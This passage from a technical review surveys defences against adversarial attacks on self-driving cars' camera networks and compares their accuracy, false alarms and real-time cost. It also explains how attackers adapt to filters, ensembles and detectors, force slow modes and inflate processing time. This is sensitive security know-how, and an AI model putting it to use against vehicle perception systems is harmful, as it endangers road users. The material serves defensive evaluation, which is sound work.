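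One way to handle the trade-off is to set a limit on the loss of clean accuracy in advance. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) does this for networks that recognise a place from a photograph. With the loss limited to five percentage points, two networks trained with its new method reached 47.3% and 55.3% accuracy under attack. Plain adversarial training produced no network within that limit. It eventually produced slightly more robust networks, but they lost roughly three times as much clean accuracy.

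#### Training against the wrong attack

In their 2025 re-evaluation of defences, Chen and colleagues retrained openpilot's network and the object detector YOLOv8 on attacked images. Openpilot's network also finds lane lines, but they measured only its estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead. Training on a mixture of four attacks cut the average error within 20 m from 34.45 m to 5.84 m under Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

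Training on a single attack could make the detector easier to fool with a different one. YOLOv8 trained on images from the RP2 attack scored an average precision of 41% for stop signs attacked with the one-step method FGSM, compared with 73% for the original detector.

Chen and colleagues also report that the mixed training made openpilot place vehicles 60 to 80 m away about 43 m too close, but only on images with random noise. Under the three real attacks, the error at that distance was below 1.5 m, so the 43 m figure may be an outlier or a misprint.

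The retrained networks appear to have been tested on images attacked in advance. New attacks computed against the retrained networks would probably do more damage.

### Filtering the image

A filter changes the image before the network processes it, and is meant to destroy the attacker's pattern while leaving the road intact. Chen and colleagues tested three simple filters and a diffusion model, which repairs the image by generating a similar clean one. The table shows the average error in openpilot's estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead under the Auto-PGD attack. A negative error means the estimate is too short.

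| Filter | Vehicle within 20 m | Vehicle at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m |
| Median blur | 25.6 m | 2.2 m |
| Fewer colour levels | 28.9 m | 0.9 m |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 5.0 m | −21.3 m |
| Diffusion repair | 5.0 m | −3.8 m |

The filter that makes random changes removed most of the error for near vehicles but made distant ones seem 21 m too close on average. The filter itself very likely caused this, because it produced a similar error (−24.2 m) on images with harmless random noise, where the error without the filter was 0.1 m. A car using it might brake for traffic that is still far away. Positive and negative errors can cancel out in these averages, so individual errors may be larger than the table shows.

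Resizing and padding would also complicate lane detection because they move lane lines within the image. The conversion to metres depends on pixel positions, so the software would have to reverse the shift exactly.

*Securing the Lane* (2025) tested defences against patch attacks on lane detection in the simulator MetaDrive, using networks including SCNN. Gaussian noise and adversarial training significantly reduced the attacks' success rate without lowering accuracy, but Gaussian blur worked poorly. This is unsurprising, because a patch on the road must already work when blurred by distance. Noise removed almost none of the false lines in the sunlight experiments, so it does not protect against every attack on lane detection.

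Filters also have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers tested denoising filters for segmentation only against limited attacks, and that stronger attacks defeated similar filters for image classifiers. An attacker who knows the filter g can maximise L(f(g(x + δ)), y) instead of L(f(x + δ), y). If the filter is random, the attacker averages over many random draws, as expectation over transformation averages over viewpoints.

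### Comparing one task with another

Objects usually have edges in the same places in a camera image, a depth map and a segmentation mask. An attack that corrupts the network's outputs can misalign these edges. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this misalignment to detect attacks on a network that predicts both depth and segmentation.

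The software extracts edges from the image and from both outputs, then scores how well each of the three pairs of edge maps matches. Each pair has its own threshold, set using clean images. If at least two scores fall below their thresholds, the software reports an attack. Extra training favours matching edges on clean images, so that a disturbance stands out more.

The table shows the share of attacked images that the method caught when it was set to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean images. KITTI and Cityscapes are both collections of street images. Attack strengths are in grey levels.

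| Disturbance | KITTI, strength 4 | KITTI, strength 8 | Cityscapes, strength 4 | Cityscapes, strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 49% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| PGD on segmentation | 31% | 71% | 85% | 100% |
| O-PGD, built to evade detectors | 26% | 62% | 89% | 100% |
| PGD on both tasks, also keeping edges consistent | 28% | 77% | 83% | 99% |

The method detects random noise at least as often as it detects PGD attacks, so it responds to disturbed images in general. That is acceptable in a car, which should not rely on either kind of image. But PGD attacks at a strength of 4 or less could greatly damage the outputs while often going undetected. A 5% false-alarm rate also means about one false alarm per second at 20 frames per second.

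Klingner and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that even an attacker with full knowledge cannot fool the detector. Rewarding attacks for edge consistency hardly changed the detection rate, but this may mean that the search for a better attack failed. The attacks also tried to make the outputs as wrong as possible everywhere, whereas an attacker who only wants to move a lane line can leave nearly all the other edges in place.

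This method is poorly suited to lane lines because paint is flat. Neither a real nor a false line produces an edge in the depth map, so the two comparisons that involve depth would barely change. A sticker on the road also produces matching edges in the image and the mask. Kerbs are more promising because their height should show up in the depth map, but a narrow error along one kerb has little effect on a score for the whole image. Klingner and colleagues suggest scoring small areas separately to catch local attacks such as patches.

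### Finding a patch and covering it

Another approach is to train a small network to find adversarial patches, then blank out those pixels before the main network processes the image. This works best if patches look unlike anything else on the road.

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested posters designed to look like road surface. The posters, 2 m wide and 4 m long, make networks that locate vehicles in 3D detect a vehicle that does not exist. A generator network learned to produce posters that resemble more than 2,000 drone photographs of real road surfaces. The paper compares these posters with an earlier, brightly patterned one. The table shows how often each made the network BEVDet detect a false vehicle within 2 m of the poster's centre in digitally altered images.

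| Defence | Conspicuous poster | Road-like poster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 62.6% |
| Finding and masking the poster | 19.7% | 32.4% |
| Further training on images with posters | under 2% | about 20% |

Masking reduced the conspicuous poster's success rate to about a fifth of its original value and the road-like poster's to about half. The road-like poster therefore became the stronger attack, although it had been the weaker one without a defence. Further training also reverses the ranking. It can remove the threat from one known pattern, but the generator can produce many others.

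The result concerns false vehicles, and neither poster was designed to defeat the masking network. It is still a concern for lane perception, because the Dirty Road Patch also imitates ordinary road damage. A network that masked anything resembling a stain or repair would cover many harmless parts of the road, perhaps including worn lane lines.

### A second opinion on each lane line

Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, leave the lane detector unchanged and add a small network that checks each line the detector reports. This network can therefore work with any lane detector.

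The defence first fits a smooth curve to the reported line. At each point along the curve, it takes a short row of image pixels at right angles to the line, then stacks these rows into a narrow upright picture. A real lane line appears in this picture as a straight stripe in the middle, whatever its curvature. A three-layer network then classifies the line as real or fake. It was trained on real lines and on invented curves that start on a real line and drift away from it.

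Xu and colleagues tested the verifier with LaneNet, a segmentation-based detector, on highway images from TuSimple. The pixel attack could change every pixel by up to 8 grey levels. The road patch, which the researchers added digitally, imitated a square of about 3 by 3 feet (0.9 by 0.9 m) lying on the road. The table shows how many fake lines the verifier missed at different settings.

| True lines wrongly rejected | Missed, ordinary pixel attack | Missed, adaptive pixel attack | Missed, adaptive road patch |
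|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

The paper reports that the verifier detects 96% of ordinary pixel attacks, 90% of adaptive ones and 98% of patches at a setting that also rejects about 5% of true lines, which is a high rate of false rejections. If errors on the two lines of a lane are independent, the verifier would reject at least one of them in nearly 10% of frames, or about two frames a second at 20 frames per second. Tracking could bridge isolated gaps, but a manufacturer might still prefer the setting that rejects 1% of true lines, where the verifier misses half of the adaptive pixel attacks.

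The adaptive attack was also weaker than it could have been. Gradients cannot pass through the step that straightens the line, so Xu and colleagues attacked the detector and then the verifier in separate stages. Repeating the two stages up to four times made the attack less successful, which suggests that each stage partly undid the other. An attack optimised against both at once would probably succeed more often.

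The verifier is most useful when the network reports a line on bare asphalt, because the upright picture then contains no paint. A white sticker or strip of sunlight creates a real bright stripe, so the verifier might well accept it. Xu and colleagues did not test such attacks.

Rejecting the fake line also doesn't recover the real one. The pixel attack erased all traces of the real lanes from LaneNet's output, so after a correct rejection the car would have no current lane lines. This is safer than following a false lane, but the car would still need another way to stay on the road.

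### Switching between networks

Shekhar and colleagues found that patches made for one segmentation network barely affected six others. A car could therefore carry several networks and choose one at random for each frame. If it had five and an attack worked on only one, the attack would affect about a fifth of the frames, and tracking could probably filter out most of the errors.

Mo, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Trained Dynamic Ensemble*, combine this idea with adversarial training. Their system keeps a varied pool of trained networks and uses the most confident one for each image. They report significantly better robustness to pixel attacks and patches, and high performance on clean images.

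Choosing a network by confidence is more predictable than choosing one at random. An attacker who knows the networks can calculate which one the system will pick, and can try to make a fooled network the most confident. Confidence is also a poor sign of correctness. For example, MapTR's uncertainty was low when it wrongly predicted symmetrical roads.

Random switching has a known counter as well. With K networks, the attacker can look for a single perturbation that raises their average loss,

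maximise (1/K) Σ L(fₖ(x + δ), y).

This is harder than fooling one network, but Shekhar and colleagues did not test such patches.

### Which defences faced an adaptive attack?

Any white-box attack on an adversarially trained network is already adaptive, because the whole defence is in the weights. Filters, detectors and ensembles have to be tested with attacks designed to defeat them.

| Defence | Source | Attack adapted to the defence |
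|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Croce and colleagues | Yes, with three complementary attacks |
| Adversarial training | Song and colleagues | Yes, but only with PGD and CW |
| Retraining, filters, diffusion repair | Chen and colleagues | None described |
| Noise, blur, adversarial training | *Securing the Lane* | None mentioned in the abstract |
| Edge comparison between tasks | Klingner and colleagues | Yes, in two ways |
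| Finding and masking posters | Wang and colleagues | None described |
| Lane verifier | Xu and colleagues | Partly, in two separate stages |
| Changing ensemble | Mo and colleagues | None mentioned in the abstract |

A defence with a "yes" in this table may still not be robust. DDC-AT, an adversarially trained network, had appeared robust when tested with white-box attacks, but Croce and colleagues later reduced its mIoU on PASCAL VOC to 0.1% with changes of only 2 grey levels.

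### Guarantees from random noise

Certified robustness provides a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the network's output, instead of relying on a search for stronger attacks. Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain this guarantee for a large network. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) adapts the method from image classification to segmentation.

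The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise of standard deviation σ to each, and segments them all. At each pixel, it counts how often each label appears. If it can show statistically that the most common label has a probability above a threshold τ, it assigns that label. Otherwise it leaves the pixel unlabelled. If it had to label every pixel, a single unstable one could invalidate the guarantee for the whole image.

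For every labelled pixel, the label stays the same under any perturbation with an L2 size of up to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

The L2 size is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The guarantee works because a small perturbation only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If a label has probability p before the attack, its probability afterwards is at least

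Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so the label's probability stays above one half for any perturbation smaller than 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The smoothed output therefore cannot change under such a perturbation.

#### How small the guaranteed limit is

An L2 size of 0.32 sounds substantial, but it covers the whole image. A colour image of 640 by 360 pixels contains 691,200 values. Spread evenly, the permitted change per value is

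0.32 / √691,200 = 0.00039,

or about a tenth of one grey level. A perturbation that changes every value by 8 grey levels has an L2 size of about 26, roughly 80 times the certified limit.

Concentrating the change in one place does not help much. A change of a single pixel from black to white has a size of 1.73. In the Tesla sticker search, the faintest strips were 7 grey levels brighter than the road. A strip that bright covering 2 by 60 pixels has a size of 0.52, so even this barely visible mark falls outside the guarantee.

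#### What it costs

Fischer and colleagues tested the method on 100 Cityscapes images. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, so they had to train the network on very noisy images. All certified rows in the table use τ = 0.75 except the last, which uses τ = 0.95 and runs the network on images shrunk to a quarter of their width and height.

| Network | Certified L2 limit | mIoU | Unlabelled pixels |
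|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 81% | 0% |
| Trained on noise, no smoothing | none | 57% | 0% |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.25 | 0.17 | 59% | 11% |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 6% | 40% |
| Smoothed, σ = 0.5, shrunken image | 0.82 | 38% | 20% |

Most of the loss comes from training on noise, and smoothing itself adds little to it. Doubling the noise at full resolution ruined the result. Shrinking the image helped by averaging out some of the noise, but it would also make thin lane lines thinner. Certifying one full-size image took about 93 seconds.

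The guarantee is statistical. Each Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, so rare errors could add up. Fischer and colleagues correct for this, so the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.9% for all labelled pixels at once. A certified label can still be wrong. If the smoothed network labels a strip of pavement "road" in the clean image, the certificate guarantees only that a small attack will not change that label.

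The method abstains mainly on pixels near the boundary between classes. In a drivable-area mask, these pixels lie along the kerb, and a planner could treat them as blocked. A lane line is only a few pixels wide, so nearly all of its pixels are near a boundary, and the certified mask might contain little of the line. Fischer and colleagues did not test lane lines.

Later research tries to reduce these losses. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) combines smoothing with diffusion models, which can remove noise from an image before segmentation. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a hierarchy of classes so that an uncertain pixel can receive a broader label. A label such as "flat ground" would be of little use to a driving system, because it would cover both the road and the pavement.

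### Guarantees against patches

A patch changes few pixels but can change them completely, so a limit on area suits it better than a limit on L2 size. Demasked Smoothing, a certified segmentation method, guarantees its result against any patch up to a chosen size, whatever its pattern or position. It makes copies of the image with different parts masked, fills in the masked parts with image-generation software, and segments each copy.

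To detect a patch, the method masks a different part of the image in each of several copies, then repairs the masked areas. The masks are chosen so that any patch of the permitted size is completely hidden by at least one mask. Suppose the network labels a certain pixel "pavement" in every repaired copy of the clean image. If an attacker adds a patch, the copy that hides it is unchanged, so the network still labels the pixel "pavement" in that copy. The attacker therefore cannot change the label to "road" in every copy. Either the label stays the same in all of them or the labels differ, which raises an alarm. An attacker could still trigger alarms deliberately, and harmless objects may also make the labels differ.

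Recovering the correct label despite the patch requires much more masking. For example, a defence could divide the image into vertical strips and make five copies, each showing only every fifth strip from a different starting point. A patch no wider than a strip can touch at most two neighbouring strips, so it affects at most two copies. If all five copies of the clean image produced the same label, at least three still produce it under attack, so the majority label cannot change. But each copy shows only a fifth of the real image, and software has to fill in the rest. This may work better for large areas of road than for a thin or broken lane line.

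The guarantee holds against adaptive attacks because it doesn't depend on the pattern inside the patch, but it does depend on the size and number of patches. With the earlier example camera (focal length 1,000 pixels, height 1.3 m), a Dirty Road Patch 5.4 m wide and 36 m long that begins 7 m ahead covers about 7.5% of a 1280 by 720 image. A mask that hid the patch would also hide the lane lines on both sides, so the image-generation software would have to estimate their positions without those pixels.

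## Which defences can run on a vehicle's computer in real time?

A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a frame every 33 ms. A car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) moves 1 m in that time. Any defence and the lane network must both finish within those 33 ms, or the car will steer by older information.

Randomised smoothing, which segments many noisy copies of each image, soon exceeds this budget. If one pass through the network takes 5 ms, 100 passes take 0.5 seconds, and the car travels 15 m before the result is ready. A car with a heading error of 1 degree drifts 26 cm sideways over that distance, more than a quarter of the 0.9 m between a centred car and its lane line.

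Only six such passes fit between two frames, which is too few for a guarantee. Suppose the software must show that a pixel's most common label has a probability above 0.75, and the chance of any false certificate in the image must stay below 0.1%. The simplest approach divides that 0.1% equally among the 245,760 pixels of a 640 by 384 image. Even if all n copies agree on a pixel, n must then satisfy

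0.75ⁿ ≤ 0.001 / 245,760,

which requires at least 68 passes, or 340 ms.

A second chip can raise the frame rate without reducing the delay before each result. If a filter takes 30 ms on one chip and the network takes 30 ms on another, they can work on successive frames at the same time and produce 33 results a second. But each result still describes the road as it was 60 ms earlier, when a car travelling at 30 m/s was 1.8 m further back.

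Adversarial training adds no time per frame, since all its extra computation happens before the car is on the road.

Average speed does not show whether a system meets every deadline. At 30 frames per second, a network that usually takes 25 ms but needs 60 ms for one frame in 1,000 misses a deadline about every 33 seconds. Engineers therefore need the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a computation can take on given hardware. The longest time measured in a test may underestimate it, because the test may not have included the slowest case.

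### Measured speeds on small computers

Most published speeds for these networks come from Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and prototypes. In *TwinLiteNet*, Che, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested their lightweight network on two of these boards, using Nvidia's TensorRT software to speed it up. The table compares their results with those for YOLOP and the more recent AurigaNet. FP32 means 32-bit floating-point numbers, the usual format for training.

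| Network | Source | Board | Precision | Frames per second | Distance per frame at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOP | Wu and colleagues | Jetson TX2 | Not stated | 23 | 1.3 m |
| TwinLiteNet | Che and colleagues | Jetson TX2 | Not stated | 25 | 1.2 m |
| TwinLiteNet | Che and colleagues | Jetson Xavier NX | Not stated | 60 | 0.5 m |
| YOLOP | Ghasemzadeh and Dehghani | Jetson Orin NX | FP32 | 4.0 | 7.5 m |
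| HybridNets | Ghasemzadeh and Dehghani | Jetson Orin NX | FP32 | 2.0 | 15.1 m |
| AurigaNet | Ghasemzadeh and Dehghani | Jetson Orin NX | FP32 | 5.1 | 5.9 m |

YOLOP's two speeds differ almost sixfold, and the lower one comes from the newer board. Image size may explain part of the gap, because Ghasemzadeh and Dehghani list an input of 640 by 640 pixels, which is two thirds more pixels than in the original. Precision and software probably explain much of the rest. A published frame rate is therefore a poor guide to speed in a car unless the test used the same board, image size and software.

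Ghasemzadeh and Dehghani describe AurigaNet's performance as real-time, but its five frames a second is too slow for motorway driving. They expect lower-precision arithmetic to make networks 1.5 to 2 times faster, which would still give AurigaNet at most about ten frames a second. Desktop tests are a poor guide to speed on the Jetson. On an RTX 4080 graphics card, YOLOP ran at 362 frames a second and AurigaNet at 217, but AurigaNet was the faster of the two on the Jetson.

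Some reported speeds cover only part of the processing a vehicle must do. *LiteViLNet* (2026) reports 22.18 frames a second on a Jetson for a road-detection network that combines camera and lidar data, but this "model-only" speed excludes steps such as reading the sensors and planning a path.

### Memory, heat and shared chips

The weights of a network like YOLOP take up little memory. Its 7.9 million parameters need about 32 MB in FP32, so an ensemble of five would need about 158 MB. The Orin NX board in the AurigaNet test had 8 GB. Intermediate results can take more memory than the weights. One of YOLOP's feature maps has 80 by 48 cells with 256 numbers each, or 3.9 MB. Smoothing that runs 100 copies of an image through the network at once would need 393 MB for that map alone.

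Repeated passes take less computation on a smaller network. *TwinLiteNet+* (2024) describes four versions of a network. The smallest needs 0.57 billion multiply-add operations per image and the largest needs 17.58 billion, so a hundred passes of the smallest take about as many operations as three passes of the largest. But the smallest version would probably lose even more accuracy when trained on the heavy noise that smoothing requires.

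Shrinking a network to make it faster can also remove a function the car needs. *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) presents a lane-departure warning system that uses TwinLiteNet without its drivable-area decoder. The system is also meant to estimate the lane's edges from the drivable area when the lane markings have worn away. Removing the decoder speeds up the network but disables this fallback unless another network supplies the drivable area.

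Heat and memory use can change a computer's speed during a long drive. A hot chip may reduce its clock speed to prevent damage. In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, Bouhlal and Brust found that warm-up affected measurements on their Jetson AGX Orin, and that long runs filled the memory and sometimes stalled processing. A five-minute speed test on a cool board could miss both problems.

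The lane network shares its chip with other tasks. Suppose it needs 10 ms, but an object detector has just started a 30 ms job that the chip cannot interrupt. The lane result arrives after 40 ms and misses its deadline, even if the chip has enough capacity on average.

### Lower-precision arithmetic

Developers often convert a trained network to 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16) or 8-bit integers (INT8). This halves or quarters the memory its weights need and usually makes the network faster. In *Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), FP16 roughly doubled the frame rate of the FasterSeg network on a Jetson AGX Xavier, with no significant change in accuracy. *RGPNet* (2019) reports an mIoU of 79.26% on Cityscapes with FP16 and 79.25% with FP32.

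Bouhlal and Brust found that their network performed worse after conversion to FP16 and went back to the original version. These comparisons also used clean images, so they don't show whether a network that resisted attacks before conversion still does so afterwards.

Rounding can change a label when two scores are close. If an INT8 network represents values from −6 to 6 in 256 steps, each step is about 0.047. A lane score of 2.31 and a background score of 2.29 then round to the same number, and the software may pick either label. An attack that brings many pixels close to a tie could affect the converted network differently from the original.

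Rounding can also make a network look more robust than it is. A rounded value usually stays the same when its input changes slightly, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no useful direction to follow. An attacker can avoid this by computing the perturbation on the FP32 version and using it against the converted one. Robustness tests of the converted network should therefore include this attack.

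A certificate for the FP32 network doesn't automatically cover the converted network. With randomised smoothing, the developer can certify the converted network by repeating the sampling on it, because the guarantee depends only on how often the network outputs each label.

### Cleaning the image takes too long

*Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes LightPure, a filter that cleans camera images before YOLOP processes them. It suppresses weak fine detail, where much of a pixel attack lies, and uses a small network to restore real texture. It adds less than 0.5% to YOLOP's parameter count.

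LightPure runs at 17.03 frames a second, or 59 ms per frame, on hardware left unidentified in the test description. That exceeds a 33 ms deadline by 26 ms, and a car at 30 m/s travels 1.8 m while LightPure processes one frame.

Under strong PGD attacks on BDD100K images, LightPure raised the attacked network's drivable-area mIoU by up to 167% and its lane-line mIoU by up to 27%, both in relative terms. YOLOP's clean drivable-area mIoU is about 91.5%, so the attack had probably cut it to 34% or less before the 167% gain. This is rare direct evidence that YOLOP's drivable-area output is vulnerable to pixel attacks.

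The smaller gain for lanes could still be an almost complete recovery. If the score averages lane and background IoU, losing every lane pixel would lower it only from about 62% to 49%, so full recovery would be a relative gain of about 27%. But the attacks targeted YOLOP without the filter, so an adaptive attack might undo much of the benefit.

Diffusion repair is much slower. Pikoulis and colleagues also tested VisionGuard, which cuts repair steps from about 1,000 to as few as 30, and a distilled version, in which a smaller network imitates the original. They used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels. The times are for a Jetson Xavier NX, and the accuracy is for image classification.

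| Defence | Time per image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | No extra time | 86.0% | 54.2% |
| Standard diffusion | 4.70 s | 87.2% | 83.1% |
| VisionGuard | 0.22 s | 89.8% | 82.4% |
| Distilled VisionGuard | 0.14 s | 80.6% | 63.6% |

Distillation reduced the time by about a third but lowered accuracy by 9 points on clean images and 19 points under attack, so a compressed defence needs its own robustness tests. A 640 by 384 frame has 240 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. If the time per pixel stayed the same, even the distilled version would need 33 seconds per frame, about 1,000 times too long. The chip may process larger images more efficiently, but probably not 1,000 times more efficiently.

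### Can the computer detect an attack from its own behaviour?

If an attack changed a chip's power use or temperature, a car could detect the attack with almost no extra computation. Bouhlal and Brust tested this idea on satellite images of ships, using ten types of disturbance, including pixel attacks, blur and inverted colours. For each type, they trained classifiers to distinguish 10,000 disturbed images from 10,000 clean ones.

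The classifiers used hardware readings such as power and temperature, image properties such as texture and fine detail, and the segmentation network's output probabilities and running times. The score is the chance that a classifier rates a disturbed image as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information | Score | False alarms per 3,000 clean images |
|---|---|---|
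| Hardware readings | 0.48–0.51 | 1,438–1,530 |
| Image properties | 1.00 | 0–19 |
| Network outputs and running times | 0.52–0.89 | 263–1,521 |

The hardware readings did not help detect attacks. A segmentation network performs the same multiplications for every image of a given size, so an attack barely changes the chip's workload. The monitoring tool also measured the whole computer, including background tasks. More precise measurements might work better, since Bouhlal and Brust cite an earlier study that detected attacks with up to 99.25% accuracy by counting cache misses (when a processor must fetch data from slower memory).

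The image-based classifiers were almost perfect, but their task was fairly easy. The PGD attack could change pixels by about 25 grey levels, three times the usual limit in the road-scene experiments. Each classifier was trained on the same disturbance it was tested on, and no attacker tried to evade it.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters at 30 frames a second. The FGSM classifier raised 14 false alarms on 3,000 clean images, which would mean about eight a minute. Because the type of attack can't be known in advance, a car might run all ten classifiers. Together they raised 75 false alarms, or up to 45 a minute if no two fell on the same image.

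Bouhlal and Brust call their method a real-time pipeline but do not report how long the image checks take. Their hardware monitoring was too slow for real-time use as tested, because the software waited a few seconds after each image for the log file to finish.

#### Attacks that bypass the image

Image checks can't detect an attacker who changes the data after the camera network has processed the frame. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied this case on an Audi Q8 test car. Three small networks predicted the car's path from 97 numbers describing its motion, its position in the lane and nearby road users. "Real-time" here means the networks ran on live data, but their predictions did not steer the car.

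Without an attack, the average errors were below 0.08 m. Ten-step PGD on the 97 numbers increased the error at the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 m. However, the attack could change every number by 0.05, whatever its unit. If the values are in metres and radians, the attack could change sideways position by only 5 cm but heading by 2.9 degrees, and could turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 m.

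This attack also needs very little computing power. One of the three networks has about 350,000 weights, so running it once takes less than a thousandth of the operations needed to run the smallest TwinLiteNet+. An attacker inside the car's computer could probably calculate a new attack for every frame, which is much harder when attacking a whole image. Spending the entire time budget on cleaning images would leave the car exposed to this attack.

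### Running the slow defence only under attack

A car could save time by running a fast network normally and a slow, certified one only when it detects a possible attack. *ARES* (2025) applies this idea to object detection. A transition manager switches to the robust detector when the system detects an attack, and a scheduler sets the order in which tasks use the processor. The scheduler includes a schedulability analysis, which checks mathematically that every task will finish before its deadline.

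Suppose the lane network needs 10 ms in every 33.3 ms frame and can interrupt a robust detector that needs 80 ms. The detector's longest response time R satisfies

R = 80 + 10 · ⌈R / 33.3⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The solution is 120 ms, because the lane network interrupts the detector four times. If the detector starts on every fourth frame, it has 133 ms and always meets its deadline. This works only if 10 ms and 80 ms are true worst-case times and the chip allows the interruptions.

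ARES processed up to 8.9 times as many frames per second as the baseline. It also improved the acceptance ratio, the share of randomly generated sets of tasks that passed the schedulability check, by 40.8% to 62.9%. The speed gain depends on how often the slower, robust detector runs. If that detector takes ten times as long as the normal one and runs on 1% of frames, the average processing time per frame rises by only 9%. During a continuous attack, it runs on every frame, so processing takes ten times as long.

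The switch also weakens the security guarantee, because the certified defence runs only if another detector notices the attack, and a patch could evade that detector. The scheduler guarantees only that the robust detector will finish on time once it has started. ARES protects object detection, so its results don't show how well the approach would work for lane lines.

### Triggering the slow mode on purpose

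An attacker could force the car into its slow mode with a conspicuous poster that sets off the trigger, without defeating the certified defence. In the example above, the robust detector produces a result every 133 ms, and a car at 30 m/s travels 4 m in that time.

False alarms can have the same effect without an attacker. Suppose the trigger wrongly fires on 5% of clean frames, the setting in Klingner and colleagues' edge comparison, and each alarm keeps the slow mode on for ten frames. If the errors are independent, the share of frames in slow mode is

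1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

With a robust detector that takes ten times as long as the normal one, the average processing time is then 4.6 times normal. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the car is in slow mode for only about 1% of frames.

Limiting how often the car may enter slow mode could let an attacker use up the limit with harmless patterns before showing the real patch. Requiring suspicious evidence in several frames would reduce false alarms but delay the defence. It is safer to reserve enough processor time for the slow mode from the start and reduce the car's speed when that mode begins. At 15 m/s, the car travels 2 m between results instead of 4 m.

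An attacker can also slow down steps whose running time depends on the image. Object detectors usually compare overlapping boxes to remove duplicates. A YOLOP-style detector produces about 15,000 boxes for a 640 by 384 image but normally discards all but 100 for low confidence. Checking those 100 against each other takes at most 4,950 comparisons. If an attack raised the confidence scores enough for the detector to keep all 15,000 boxes, it could need more than 110 million comparisons.

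AurigaNet's method of separating drivable areas has a similar weakness. It groups pixels by repeatedly comparing their features, and the number of repetitions can vary between images. The developer can limit the number of boxes and repetitions to keep processing time predictable, but then has to check what the car does when the software reaches a limit, since the software might discard a real vehicle or leave two road areas joined.

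As with camera health checks, an attacker can set off an alarm to make the car stop or request a takeover. A faster computer does not prevent this, so the car's response must be safe even when the alarm is false.

### Costs compared

Adversarial training fits most easily into the time budget. Small checks on the network's output come next, although nobody has measured how fast most of these checks run on a vehicle's computer. Smoothing and diffusion repair have been far too slow in measurements so far.

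The table combines these results with those for defences described earlier. The times come from different hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The last column is inferred from how each method works, because none of the studies measured worst-case execution time. Dashes mark missing measurements.

| Defence | Extra time per frame | Extra memory | Clean accuracy | False alarms | Timing |
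|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | None | 9 points lower mIoU on Cityscapes (EroSeg) | None | Same as the ordinary network |
| Simple filters | – | – | No loss reported for added noise, in simulation | None | Predictable |
| LightPure | 59 ms | Under 0.5% more parameters | – | None | Predictable, with a fixed number of steps |
| Diffusion repair | 0.14–4.7 s for a 32 by 32 image | – | 4–13 points lower on CIFAR-10 | None | Predictable but far too slow |
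| Edge comparison between tasks | – | – | – | 5% of frames at the tested setting | Mostly predictable |
| Lane verifier | – | – | Lane detector unchanged | 1–10% of true lines, depending on the setting | Depends on the number of lines |
| Image-property classifiers | – | – | Network unchanged | Up to 0.6% of ship images per classifier | Mostly predictable |
| Random choice among five networks | None if all are equally fast | Four more sets of weights | – | None | Predictable if all stay in memory |
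| Randomised smoothing | 0.5 s for 100 passes of 5 ms; 93 s measured for one full-size image | More if copies run together | 81% to 59% mIoU on Cityscapes | 11% of pixels left unlabelled | Predictable but far too slow |
| Certified patch detection | Several passes plus image repair; – | – | – | – | Predictable if the number of masks is fixed |
| Robust detector on demand (ARES) | Low normally, full cost under attack; – | A second detector | – | – | Guaranteed if the worst-case times are correct |

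## What must a safety case show about deliberate attacks?

To show that a car is safe, a manufacturer needs more than a defence that works and finishes on time. It must also explain how its tests, defences and fallbacks work together, and where they might fail. Engineers do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

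*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, evidence establishes facts that people can trust, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car stays in its lane when someone has painted a false line on the road, and offer as evidence 500 simulated drives past false lines without a lane departure. The argument would have to explain why the simulator represents real roads and why the simulated lines represent the ones an attacker would choose.

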